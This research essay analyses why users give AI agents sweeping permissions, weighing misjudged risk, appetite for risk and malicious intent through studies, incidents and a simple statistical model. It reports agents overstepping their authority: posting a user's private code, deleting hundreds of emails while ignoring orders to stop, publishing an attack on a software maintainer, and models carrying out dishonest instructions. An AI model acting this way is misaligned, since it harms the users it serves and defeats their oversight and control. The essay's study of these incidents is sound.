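Whether users are too optimistic also depends on how agents behave. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded a user's instructions and turned them into 286 test tasks. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but doesn't authorise it to post there. In one run, the agent published the user's sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix.

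The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents could always complete the task without exceeding their authority, but nothing technically prevented them from exceeding it, and they did in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and the setup, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

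Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and designed each one to put some pressure on the agent to overstep, so the figure doesn't mean that one everyday task in five goes wrong. It also isn't evidence that users are mistaken, since a user who expected overreach in a fifth of such tasks would have been about right.

However, the study helps explain how users could become too optimistic. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task and in about a fifth of those in which they failed, so completing the task was almost no indication of whether an agent had stayed within its instructions. Users who judge an agent only by the finished work will miss most of what it did along the way, and they will all err toward optimism.

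Users may also worry only about hackers and so underestimate the risk from ordinary work. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as those that can arise from a user's own instructions or files, compared with 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that people rely on finished work. One interviewee would ask an agent to build something, check a few functions and carry on without reading the code. In the main experiment, 36 participants worked through programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily spotted faulty code when it failed visible checks, but when a hidden defect passed those checks, they often missed it and were still highly confident.

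Many of these participants checked the code, but with general tests that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of the defect but misunderstood it. Inattention alone therefore doesn't explain their errors. Passing tests gave them all the same false reassurance, so the errors look more like shared bias than random noise. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* warns that the confidence an agent expresses may also mislead its users.

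### Summer Yue's inbox

Even an expert can draw the wrong conclusion from a run of good results. In February 2026, Summer Yue let an OpenClaw agent work on her email. She is a director of alignment at Meta, a field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. She had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted hundreds of messages without asking, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. It did not stop when she ordered it to, as Futurism's *Safety Last* describes, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

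Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the agent had handled a "toy" inbox well for weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that her real inbox was too large for the "check with me" instruction that had worked in the trial. The article also mentions compaction, in which an agent condenses a long conversation to make room for more and can lose an instruction.

Yue intended to give the agent very little autonomy and wanted it to ask her first, so this wasn't a case of unusual risk appetite. But she relied on an instruction that the model could lose or fail to follow, rather than a limit that the software enforced. Other people could easily make the same mistake, because nothing in a chat window shows that typing "confirm before acting" is weaker than changing a permission setting.

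She also concluded too much from the trial. Suppose she had run the agent once a day for three weeks. Even an agent that failed in one run out of ten would have an 11% chance of completing all 21 runs without a mistake. And if the agent was more likely to fail in a large inbox than in a small one, no number of successful runs in the small one would have revealed that.

One incident can't show whether such errors are noise or a shared bias. But when people judge agents by their own experience, noise will tend to make most of them underestimate the risk and the rest overestimate it. In the running example, a user with a weight of 1 should refuse if the true chance of failure is 3% a month. After a year, however, 69% of users will have had no failures. If users rely only on their own record, this group will put the monthly chance at zero and grant the permission, while those who have had a failure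 will put it at 8% or more and refuse.

These estimates average exactly 3%, and each user's error is independent, so the errors are noise and not bias. But they aren't symmetrical and can mislead a majority, because when failures are rare, many users see none and a few see too many.

Few people rely only on their own record with an agent, but those who give it too much weight will make a milder version of the same error. Overweighting it also worsens the unilateralist's curse. If four colleagues have each used the agent separately for a year, and any of them can now give it access to a database they share, there is a 99% chance that at least one has a spotless record to cite.

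## Evidence that users accept different risks or intend different things

Some users may knowingly give an agent more than it needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which of their data it could share. Each person answered 20 questions drawn from eight areas of life, including travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they could agree to share it always or just once, or refuse once or for good. In five of the questions, the agent also requested data that the task didn't require. Every question carried a warning that this might happen.

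Participants also picked out the data they thought the agent would need for some tasks. This makes it possible to separate people who misunderstood a request from people who understood it and shared the data anyway:

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | How often they shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

People shared data about twice as often when they wrongly thought the agent needed it as when they correctly saw that it didn't, which is evidence of error. But they still shared 38% of the data they knew was unnecessary, and misunderstanding the task can't explain that.

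Some of this data was probably too trivial to protect. For example, people shared the name of an online workspace unnecessarily in 89% of cases. They also withheld data the agent needed, including passport information in 54% of cases and social security numbers in 46%. Wu and colleagues think many of these refusals were deliberate, since people who withheld such data often said they were worried about privacy in that area.

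The study doesn't fully isolate preference, because participants were asked what each task required but not how likely the data was to leak. Two people who knew the agent didn't need a bank account number could still disagree about the danger of sharing it. Participants also had no real data at stake, and they had answered privacy questions beforehand that were meant to make them more careful.

### Differences between people and between situations

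Wu and colleagues' participants gave permanent permission for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. They disagreed most about sensitive data. Judging from the reported spread of answers, they split almost evenly over account credentials, while about 98% made the same choice about their music listening history.

Individuals were fairly consistent. For 46% of participants, the share of requests they allowed hardly changed from one area of life to another. Wu and colleagues built a model to predict people's permanent decisions. Given only details such as age, education, use of AI and attitude to privacy, it was right 67% of the time, no better than always guessing "share" (69%). Given the person's earlier decisions and those of similar people, it was right 85% of the time. So people differ in a lasting way, either in their preferences or in the errors they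 repeat, but it is hard to tell how they differ from the way they describe themselves.

Stated attitudes were poor predictors in other comparisons too. Participants who said they worried about financial privacy gave permanent permission for financial data just as often as everyone else. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used nine language models to predict the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including this one, based on each person's background, experience and attitudes. The best model matched 40% of the answers, and attitudes alone were often not the most useful information. This may partly reflect the models' limitations, but it is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask users how cautious they are.

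The 18 software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2026 mostly explained their decisions by the situation. The researchers then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant access if the agent can only read | 98% |
| More likely if it runs in an isolated environment | 82% |
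| More likely if the access has clear limits | 81% |
| More likely if they trust the tool or its maker | 57% |
| Less likely if the agent wants to delete files | 69% |
| Less likely if the request doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never grant full administrator access | 56% |
| Would never let the agent delete anything | 23% |

Most of the conditions that made people more willing also reduce what they could lose, or the chance of losing it. A programmer who refuses an agent on a work laptop but trusts it in an isolated environment can have the same appetite for risk in both places. Similarly, one interviewee relied on backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of code, so that mistakes could be undone. But the answers also show real disagreement, since 44% of respondents didn't rule out full administrator access, which is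 dangerous on almost any machine.

Time pressure is harder to classify. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they wouldn't read anything the agent wrote, and would just test the result and ship it. Another interviewee hoped for the best. A deadline leaves less time for interruptions, so granting autonomy becomes more useful even if the user sees the risk as clearly as before. The deadline may equally stop the user from thinking about the risk at all.

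Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. A system trained on this person's clicks would predict that they wanted the agent to have access to nearly everything. Wu and colleagues had better data for their model, because people had deliberately chosen "always" or "never" after a warning.

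Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online forums, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general. Respondents may also have overstated their own caution. Nearly half said they read permission requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused.

### Risk appetite as a stable trait

Psychologists have found that people have a lasting general attitude to risk, but the evidence for it depends on the measure used. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking. People's answers to different questionnaires about their own willingness to take risks agreed well, and a general factor behind them was stable over six months. Laboratory tasks, such as choosing between lotteries,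 agreed poorly with the questionnaires and with each other. There were also more specific factors for particular kinds of risk, so someone who takes risks when skiing may still be careful with money.

If this holds for agents, some users are probably more permissive than others by temperament, but a lottery task would be a poor way to identify them. A questionnaire would give more consistent results when repeated, though the privacy studies suggest it might not predict which permissions users grant.

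*Perceived Risk Attitudes* (Weber and Milliman, 1997) examined how people chose between commuter trains with uncertain arrival times, and how they picked stocks after a run of good or bad results. Many people seemed to become more or less willing to take risks as the situation changed, but mostly because the options looked more or less risky to them. After the researchers accounted for this, most people's attitude to risk stayed the same.

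An agent user could change in the same way. In the running example, a user with a weight of 3 refuses the permission while they put the monthly chance of failure at 1%. If a few good months lower their estimate to 0.5%, they grant it. The true chance is still 1%, so the user now underestimates the danger, but their appetite for risk hasn't changed. An observer who assumed the user knew the true chance would wrongly conclude that the user's weight had dropped below 2.

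### Why experienced users approve more

People let Claude Code do more as they get used to it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

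New users may have been too cautious. Anthropic's staff had some reason to become less cautious. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the number of times they had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If other users saw similar improvements, they may have corrected an estimate that was too pessimistic.

But a run of good results is very weak evidence that disasters are rare. Even at a 2% monthly chance of serious failure, the most that a user with a weight of 1 should accept in the running example, a user has a 5% chance of going 148 months without one. So a user would need more than 12 years of trouble-free use to be reasonably sure from personal experience that the risk was low enough. The users in Anthropic's figures had signed up after September 19, 2025, and the company published the study the following February, so they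 had less than six months of experience. Those who decided that serious failures were rare may have been right, but they can't have learned it from their own sessions.

Anthropic prefers the explanation that users change how they supervise. Instead of approving each step, they let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. This fits Salerno and colleagues' findings, in which 69% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work, 52% said they checked the result at the end, and about half said they set limits in advance. If watching works as well as approving each step, a user who makes this change hasn't necessarily accepted more risk.

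The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Users who approve each action can refuse one without interrupting, so turning approvals off would by itself increase interruptions somewhat. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more guidance, as Anthropic acknowledges. People rarely seem to interrupt because they have seen something dangerous. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder wrote that they "don't intervene much more often". An agent can also delete a folder before anyone has time to interrupt it.

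Habituation is another possibility, since people stop paying attention to a prompt they have seen hundreds of times. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and many of Salerno and colleagues' respondents noticed themselves becoming less careful. Habituation better explains why people approve prompts without reading them than why they change a setting, but the first can lead to the second. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were moving towards bypassing permission checks entirely. Those engineers wanted fewer interruptions, which isn't the same as wanting more risk.

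It is also possible that no individual user became more permissive. Suppose a fifth of new users always let the agent run without approval and the rest never do. If the permissive users were 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions, they would make up about 40% of those who got there, and the rate of running without approval would double.

Selection effects deserve more weight than they usually get, because anyone who reached 750 sessions in this period was a very unusual user. They had at most five months, so they averaged nearly five sessions a day, including weekends. People who use an agent that much see more prompts, so they gain more by turning them off. Others may have given up on the product because they found the prompts tiresome but didn't dare to switch them off.

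Anthropic groups its figures by how many sessions an account has had and doesn't report following the same people over time. If it examined the first 50 sessions of only those users who eventually reached 750, a rate of 40% would mean that the permissive users were the ones who stayed, while a rate of 20% would mean that people had changed, though it wouldn't explain why. The figures don't establish a single explanation, but the idea that users are correcting excess caution looks like the least convincing explanation for why they accept rare, serious risks.

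### OpenClaw users who had heard the warnings

OpenClaw's users can hardly have missed that it was risky. In February, Fortune reporter Goldman (2026) wrote that it had for weeks shown "just how reckless AI agents can get" while gaining devoted followers. Users have to acknowledge the risks during setup, according to *The OpenClaw Security Saga* by the security company Cyera. But Cyera doubts that many people read the instructions, so this acknowledgement is poor evidence that they understood the risks.

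One reason to accept the risk is that the access that makes an agent dangerous also makes it useful. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, points out that agents have to read people's files, use their credentials and run commands to be useful. A user who blocks all of that is safer but loses most of the reason for installing the agent.

Du (2026) surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw for *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 3.18 for statements such as "Using OpenClaw involves potential risks" and 3.90 for statements about continuing to use it. So the typical respondent saw some risk and planned to keep using OpenClaw.

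That is consistent with a considered choice but doesn't establish one. The averages don't show whether the people who saw the most risk were the ones who planned to continue. Du found that people who perceived more risk tended to distrust OpenClaw more, and those who distrusted it were less inclined to keep using it. Users can also agree that risks exist but disagree about how large they are. A user who puts the monthly chance of disaster at one in a million and another who puts it at one in ten could both tick "agree".

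Reddit posts give a better sense of how differently people handle the same danger. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 posts in which people described their own experience of OpenClaw between January and April 2026. One person was getting their agent a phone number and a debit card "with access to capital". Another ran OpenClaw on a rented server so it couldn't reach their files. A third was afraid to connect it to their company's data.

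Another poster listed OpenClaw's known security flaws, explained that its default settings left its control panel open to the internet, and described four ways to secure it. Posts about exposure to risk mostly described access that people had granted, not harm they had suffered, so at least some users thought about the danger before anything went wrong.

These examples show that users handle the danger differently, but not how many users fall into each group. Ma and colleagues counted posts rather than people, so one enthusiast could be counted many times. We also don't know whether the person with the debit card had considered the risk and accepted it or had never thought about it. Reddit users who write about their agents are unlikely to be typical of everyone who installed one.

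### Users who want the harm, or don't ask

Intent may depend partly on how people give instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis and colleagues paid participants more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they told a machine what to report for each roll. Only 12–16% were honest when they instead set the machine a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

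Participants who set the machine a goal could profit from misreported die rolls without telling it to lie. Most participants behaved this way, so a small group of unusually dishonest people can't explain the result. It suggests that a vague instruction makes wrongdoing easier to accept, and that some users may like broad autonomy partly because they don't have to spell out what they want. However, misreporting a few die rolls at the experimenters' expense is much less serious than stealing someone's savings.

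Köbis and colleagues also let participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model to carry out. Human agents often refused fully dishonest instructions, even though they would have earned more by obeying. The language models usually complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance but seldom eliminated it. A malicious user may therefore meet less resistance from an AI agent than from a human assistant.

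Outside a laboratory, it can be much harder to tell what a user wanted. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular code library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human to be responsible for such contributions. The agent then researched his background and published a blog post attacking him as a prejudiced gatekeeper.

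In his posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent's operator later contacted him anonymously. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they hadn't told the agent to attack him or read its post about him before it appeared, and that they had usually told it to answer people without asking. But the agent's instructions encouraged it to have strong opinions and not to back down.

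If the operator was telling the truth, they didn't want the harm and were either reckless, if they had seen the danger, or negligent, if they hadn't. But they had good reason to deny a worse motive, and nobody can check what an anonymous person intended. Two details suggest that they cared more about their own losses than about other people's. They ran the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected their personal data but not the people the agent wrote about, and they left it running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh.

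Criminals are a clearer example of users who intend different things. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with access to other models bought from illicit resellers. The agency said that the methods weren't new, but that agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. These users grant autonomy for the same reason as many honest ones, to get more done with less effort. Their choice doesn't depend on misjudging the harm to their victims, because they make their money by causing it.

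The agency's account shows that malicious use is growing, but not what share of permissive users are malicious. Activity records don't show that share either, because a company testing its own defences and a thief may give an agent almost the same instructions. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million agent actions for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. One of the riskiest groups, which involved hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary software features, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes that many such actions were security tests, but it couldn't tell from the records which ones were real.

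## Which cause dominates, among ordinary users and among the most permissive

Whether error, appetite or intent dominates depends on what we want to explain. We could ask what causes the ordinary differences between users, such as why one programmer reads every command while a colleague reads none. We could also ask why a few people allow nearly everything, or what causes the harm that agents do, much of which may come from a small share of users. Even in a simple model, these three questions can have different answers.

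### Splitting permissiveness into error and appetite

Taking logarithms of the rule for granting autonomy turns its product of weight, estimated probability and counted loss into a sum, so each cause adds its own amount to a user's permissiveness. Suppose first that all users have the same benefit, possible loss and true risk, and differ only in their estimates and weights. We can then score each user against a typical, well-informed one:

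**score = ln(true probability ÷ estimated probability) + ln(typical weight ÷ user's weight)**

The first term, the error part, is positive for anyone who underestimates the risk, and the second, the appetite part, is positive for anyone bolder than usual. For example, if the true chance of failure is 1% a month and the typical weight is 3, the typical user wants a benefit of at least $150 a month before risking $5,000. Someone who estimates the chance at 0.5% and has a weight of 1.5 gets 0.69 from each part, for a score of 1.39. They will accept a quarter of the usual benefit, or $37.50 a month.

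If users also differ in the benefits they get or in the losses they count, the appetite part includes those differences, so it covers everything except misjudged risk.

Now suppose that the two parts are independent and normally distributed across users, each with a mean of zero. Call their variances σ<sub>E</sub>² for error and σ<sub>A</sub>² for appetite. The variance of the score is σ<sub>E</sub>² + σ<sub>A</sub>². The covariance between the error part and the score is just σ<sub>E</sub>², because the appetite part is unrelated to error. The best straight-line prediction of one quantity from another has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor, and for normal distributions that line gives the exact average:

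**expected error part = score × σ<sub>E</sub>² ÷ (σ<sub>E</sub>² + σ<sub>A</sub>²)**

Error's expected share of a user's score is therefore its share of the variance. If the standard deviations are 1 for error and 0.5 for appetite, that share is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. If they are swapped, it is 20%. In the first case, a user with a score of 2 gets, on average, 1.6 from error and 0.4 from appetite. This corresponds to underestimating the risk about fivefold and giving it about two-thirds of the typical weight.

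Spinnewijn (2017), in *Heterogeneity, Demand for Insurance, and Adverse Selection*, similarly splits people's willingness to pay for insurance into its true value to them and their error in judging that value. Even if these errors average zero across the population, buyers overestimate the value on average, because people who overestimate it are more likely to buy. In the same way, permissive users tend to be the ones who underestimated the risk.

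Mistakes can be expensive even when they explain only a minority of the differences in people's choices. In a numerical example based on employer-provided health insurance, Spinnewijn took the variation in demand that people's actual risks did not explain and attributed a quarter of it to mistakes and similar obstacles. This doubled the estimated cost of inefficient prices.

### Ten malicious users among 10,000

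Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary users, with standard deviations of 1 for error and 0.5 for appetite, and 10 more who want to cause harm. The formula is undefined for the malicious users, because they count the harm as a benefit, and a negative loss has no logarithm. But they would grant autonomy even if it saved them no time, so assume all 10 score above 5.

| Score above | Benefit such a user would accept instead of $150 | Ordinary users | Malicious users | Malicious share |
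|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | less than $7.50 | 36 | 10 | 22% |
| 4 | less than $2.75 | 1.7 | 10 | 85% |
| 5 | less than $1 | 0.04 | 10 | 99.6% |

Misjudged risk explains 80% of the differences in permissiveness among ordinary users here, and most of the permissiveness of the 36 who score above 3. On average, those 36 underestimate the risk about 14-fold and give it half the typical weight. But almost everyone who scores above 5 is malicious, although only one user in a thousand is.

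Some malicious users would score much lower, because they supervise their agents closely to make sure an attack works. If only five of the 10 malicious users scored above 5, they would still make up 99% of everyone above that score. The result depends much more on how quickly the number of ordinary users falls at high scores.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured either variance for agent users, or what share of users are malicious.

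### Fat tails, correlation and shared bias

Normal distributions make extreme values very rare. Fat tails make them more common, which can change the most permissive group considerably while hardly changing the differences among ordinary users. The table shows the results for the 10,000 ordinary users under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Error's share of the differences | Score above 3 | Score above 5 |
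|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal parts, as before | 80% | 36 | 0.04 |
| 1% of users have a standard deviation of 3 for error | 81% | 52 | 5 |
| 1% of users have a standard deviation of 3 for appetite | 75% | 53 | 6 |
| Correlation of +0.5 between the parts | 71% | 117 | 0.8 |
| Correlation of −0.5 between the parts | 100% | 3 | under 0.001 |
| Everyone also underestimates the risk 2.7-fold | 80% | 368 | 1.7 |

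If 1% of users misjudge risk wildly, about five ordinary users score above 5, and the malicious share of everyone scoring above 5 falls from nearly all to two-thirds. If 1% of users instead have wildly different appetites for risk, error still explains three-quarters of the differences among ordinary users, but appetite accounts for about 90% of ordinary users' scores above 5. So we can't infer why the most permissive users are permissive from what explains the differences among everyone else.

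Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to maximise it. Research on it treats a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, much as a user's permissiveness can be treated as appetite for risk plus error in judging it. Choosing the highest-scoring option is then like looking at the most permissive user. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that a high score stays informative about the goal for a long time if the discrepancy is normally distributed. If the discrepancy follows a power law, which has a much fatter tail, the highest scores can go with worse results. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if two parts of a sum are independent, and one has a thin enough tail while the other has a finite average but no upper limit, the second grows without limit as the total rises. So if users' errors are normally distributed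 and appetite has no upper limit, the most permissive users will have extreme appetites, even if error explains most of the differences among ordinary users.

The dependence between the goal and the discrepancy also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which this dependence makes the goal lowest when the measure is highest.

There is some reason to expect that agent users' appetite for risk is correlated with how much they underestimate it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices, some of them risky, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. People's predictions were strongly correlated with their own choices. If the same is true of agents, a cautious user will expect a cautious agent and may underestimate the danger more than a bold user does, which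 would make the correlation negative. But users who badly want the convenience may talk themselves into a low estimate of the risk, which would make it positive.

A strong enough negative correlation between error and appetite could reverse the usual pattern. If the standard deviations were 0.5 for error and 1 for appetite, and the correlation were below −0.5, permissive users would on average overestimate the risk, but they would be so much bolder than other people that they granted autonomy anyway.

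A bias that everyone shares raises every score equally, so it doesn't change how much of the difference between users comes from error. But if all users underestimated the risk 2.7-fold, ten times as many would score above 3. A shared error can therefore be the main reason users give agents so much autonomy without explaining why some give more than others.

### The nearest measurements

To estimate the two variances, researchers would need to measure what people believe about an agent's failures, how much risk they accept, and how much autonomy they grant. No study appears to have measured all three in the same people.

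Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, came closest to testing which cause dominates. They asked 267 American adults to choose between pairs of lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI agent to choose for them. One agent received a participant's instructions, and another received a record of the participant's 13 earlier choices. Participants picked which agent would act for them. They also guessed how well each agent would predict their choices and completed investment tasks that measured their attitudes to risk.

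Most participants (82%) chose an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other. But when one agent did better, only 56% chose it, which is not reliably better than chance. This suggests that people can act on their beliefs and still delegate badly because those beliefs are wrong. However, everyone had to pick an agent, so the experiment can't show why some people grant agents more autonomy than others do.

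An older experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), let some people delegate a logic task to another person and others to an artificial agent. It recorded whether they delegated, how well they thought they had performed and their attitudes to risk. But a person's view of their own performance isn't an estimate of how often an agent fails.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks an agent might do. People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money. They wanted less if they thought handing over the task would make their lives less fulfilling. Trust is partly a belief about how well the agent works, whereas savings and fulfilment are things a person gains or loses. Both seem to matter, but the survey doesn't separate errors in people's trust from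 differences in their appetite for risk.

Insurance researchers have studied a similar problem for much longer, and their answers conflict. Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, found that car insurance customers differed more in their aversion to risk than in their actual risk of making a claim. But Ericson, Kircher and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, point out that such estimates assume people know the true odds, an assumption Manski questioned.

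Ericson and colleagues therefore used only people's choices from menus of plans. Very risk-averse people value the first part of their coverage highly but care much less about the last part. People who expect to make a claim, but aren't especially risk averse, value each part more evenly. Plans with different levels of coverage therefore attract different people. On the Massachusetts health insurance exchange, Ericson and colleagues could explain everyone's choices with differences in perceived risk alone, but not with differences in risk aversion alone. Some people really are sicker than others, though, so this doesn't show that error dominates either.

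### The best case for each cause

The case for misjudged risk is strongest where the danger is rare and looks like routine work. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic also had a model re-grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was on the level of damage to a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The manual users had kept approval prompts on, so they presumably wanted some control, but they approved the harmful actions.

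The sample included only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data, so these percentages don't apply to users in general. Some of these users may have knowingly accepted the risk, but accidental approval seems the more natural explanation for people who had chosen to review each action. Because most testers shared this failure, though, it better explains why users in general allow so much than why some allow more than others.

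There is a strong case that appetite, in the broad sense, explains those differences, because users' benefits and stakes can vary enormously. Backups that cut a $5,000 loss to $500 add 2.3 to a user's score. A user would have to underestimate the risk tenfold to get the same effect. Some users must make mistakes that large, but differences in backups are ordinary. Many permissions may also carry little risk. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as apparently irreversible, though one of those could outweigh thousands of harmless ones.

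People who know their field may also gain more from granting autonomy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert in the subject. Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, against 15% for novices. Someone who succeeds about twice as often has more reason to let the agent keep working. But Claude rated people's expertise from the transcripts, and a precise instruction can lead to many actions even if the user approves every one.

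The case for boldness alone is weaker. Spinnewijn notes that direct measures of risk preference often explain little of people's insurance choices, and that evidence that people's preferences carry over from one kind of insurance to another is limited. If agent users are similar, the appetite part of their scores probably reflects mostly differences in what they stand to gain or lose.

The case for malicious intent as the main cause is strongest when we consider the worst harm. An accident can damage only what the user's agent can reach, but an attacker looks for valuable targets and tries again after a failure. Suppose that 2,500 of the 10,000 ordinary users let an agent act alone, each with a 1% monthly chance of losing $5,000. Their expected losses total $125,000 a month. The 10 malicious users would cause more harm than that if they each stole more than $12,500 a month on average, which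 seems a modest sum for a professional thief.

Rare accidents could change this result. If each of the 2,500 users also had a one-in-100,000 monthly chance of causing a $10 million disaster at work, expected losses would rise by $250,000 a month. The malicious users would then have to cause an average of $37,500 in losses each to do more harm overall. Honest employees often have access to systems that an attacker would struggle to enter, so the most permissive users aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Intent is probably the main cause among people who would let an agent do anything, but whether it also causes most of the worst harm depends on how often ordinary mistakes reach critical systems.

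### How the answer changes with experience

Feedback can make error explain less of the difference between users, and appetite more, even if nobody's appetite changes. If experience halves the standard deviation of users' errors from 1 to 0.5, while that of appetite stays at 0.5, error's share of the differences falls from 80% to 50%. If errors halve again, it falls to 20%. Users who knowingly accepted the risk have no such error to correct, so feedback doesn't give them that reason to change.

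This kind of learning works best for frequent, small failures. If an agent has a 20% chance of misfiling a document each week, 95% of users will see it happen within three months. If it has a 1% chance of deleting a database each month, 97% will see no such failure in that time, and the rest will learn about the risk by losing a database.

People also update their beliefs about an AI's accuracy too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed by task. Participants' beliefs about that accuracy strongly influenced whether they accepted its answers. As they saw results, their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. If the evidence should have lowered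 someone's belief from 90% to 80%, it would have fallen to only about 85%.

Participants also carried their beliefs into new tasks. Those who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a rating 3–4 points higher, although its accuracy on the new task could be quite different. Someone who has seen an agent edit hundreds of documents well may likewise be too confident at first about letting it make payments. Frequent small successes could therefore make users misjudge the risk of rare disasters even more.

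He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices more accurately. Users who expect a new model to fail as often as its predecessor can also misjudge the risk, underestimating it if the new model fails more often and overestimating it if it fails less often.

In a fast-growing product, error can also keep explaining most of the differences between users even while each of them is learning, because new users bring new errors. Anthropic says that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so at least half of them had only a few weeks' experience. If newcomers' errors had a standard deviation of 1 and earlier users had halved theirs, error would account for 71% of the variance across the two groups, even though experience had cut its share to 50% among the earlier users.

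## Which remedies work against which cause

If new users keep arriving with new errors, experience alone won't correct misjudged risk. Other remedies can improve a user's estimate of the risk, make the user take other people's losses into account, or limit what the agent can access. Each works against only some of the causes of sweeping autonomy, so a remedy aimed at the wrong cause may not change the user's choice.

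### Incident data and second opinions

A user who underestimates the risk needs a better estimate, and hardly anyone can get one from their own sessions. One user would need more than 12 years without a failure to rule out a monthly risk of 2%. A thousand users who shared their records could do it in about a month. If the true risk were 1%, they would expect ten failures, and that count would put the true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8% with 95% confidence.

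Those records have to include users who had no failures, because a rate can't be calculated from a list of accidents alone. They also have to be nearly complete. If people reported only a third of failures, the published risk would be 0.33% a month, which is what the cautious user B already believed. B would take the figure as confirmation and keep a permission they would have withdrawn if they had seen the true figure.

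Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing information can itself be risky. An account of how someone tricked an agent into sending out passwords could help the next attacker. Developers could publish the number of failures for each kind of task immediately and withhold the details of the attack until they have fixed the flaw.

Better information also helps only users who can act on it. Michael and Roesner found that once users had let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, they couldn't withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions still had it when reopened. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for permission systems, of which only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

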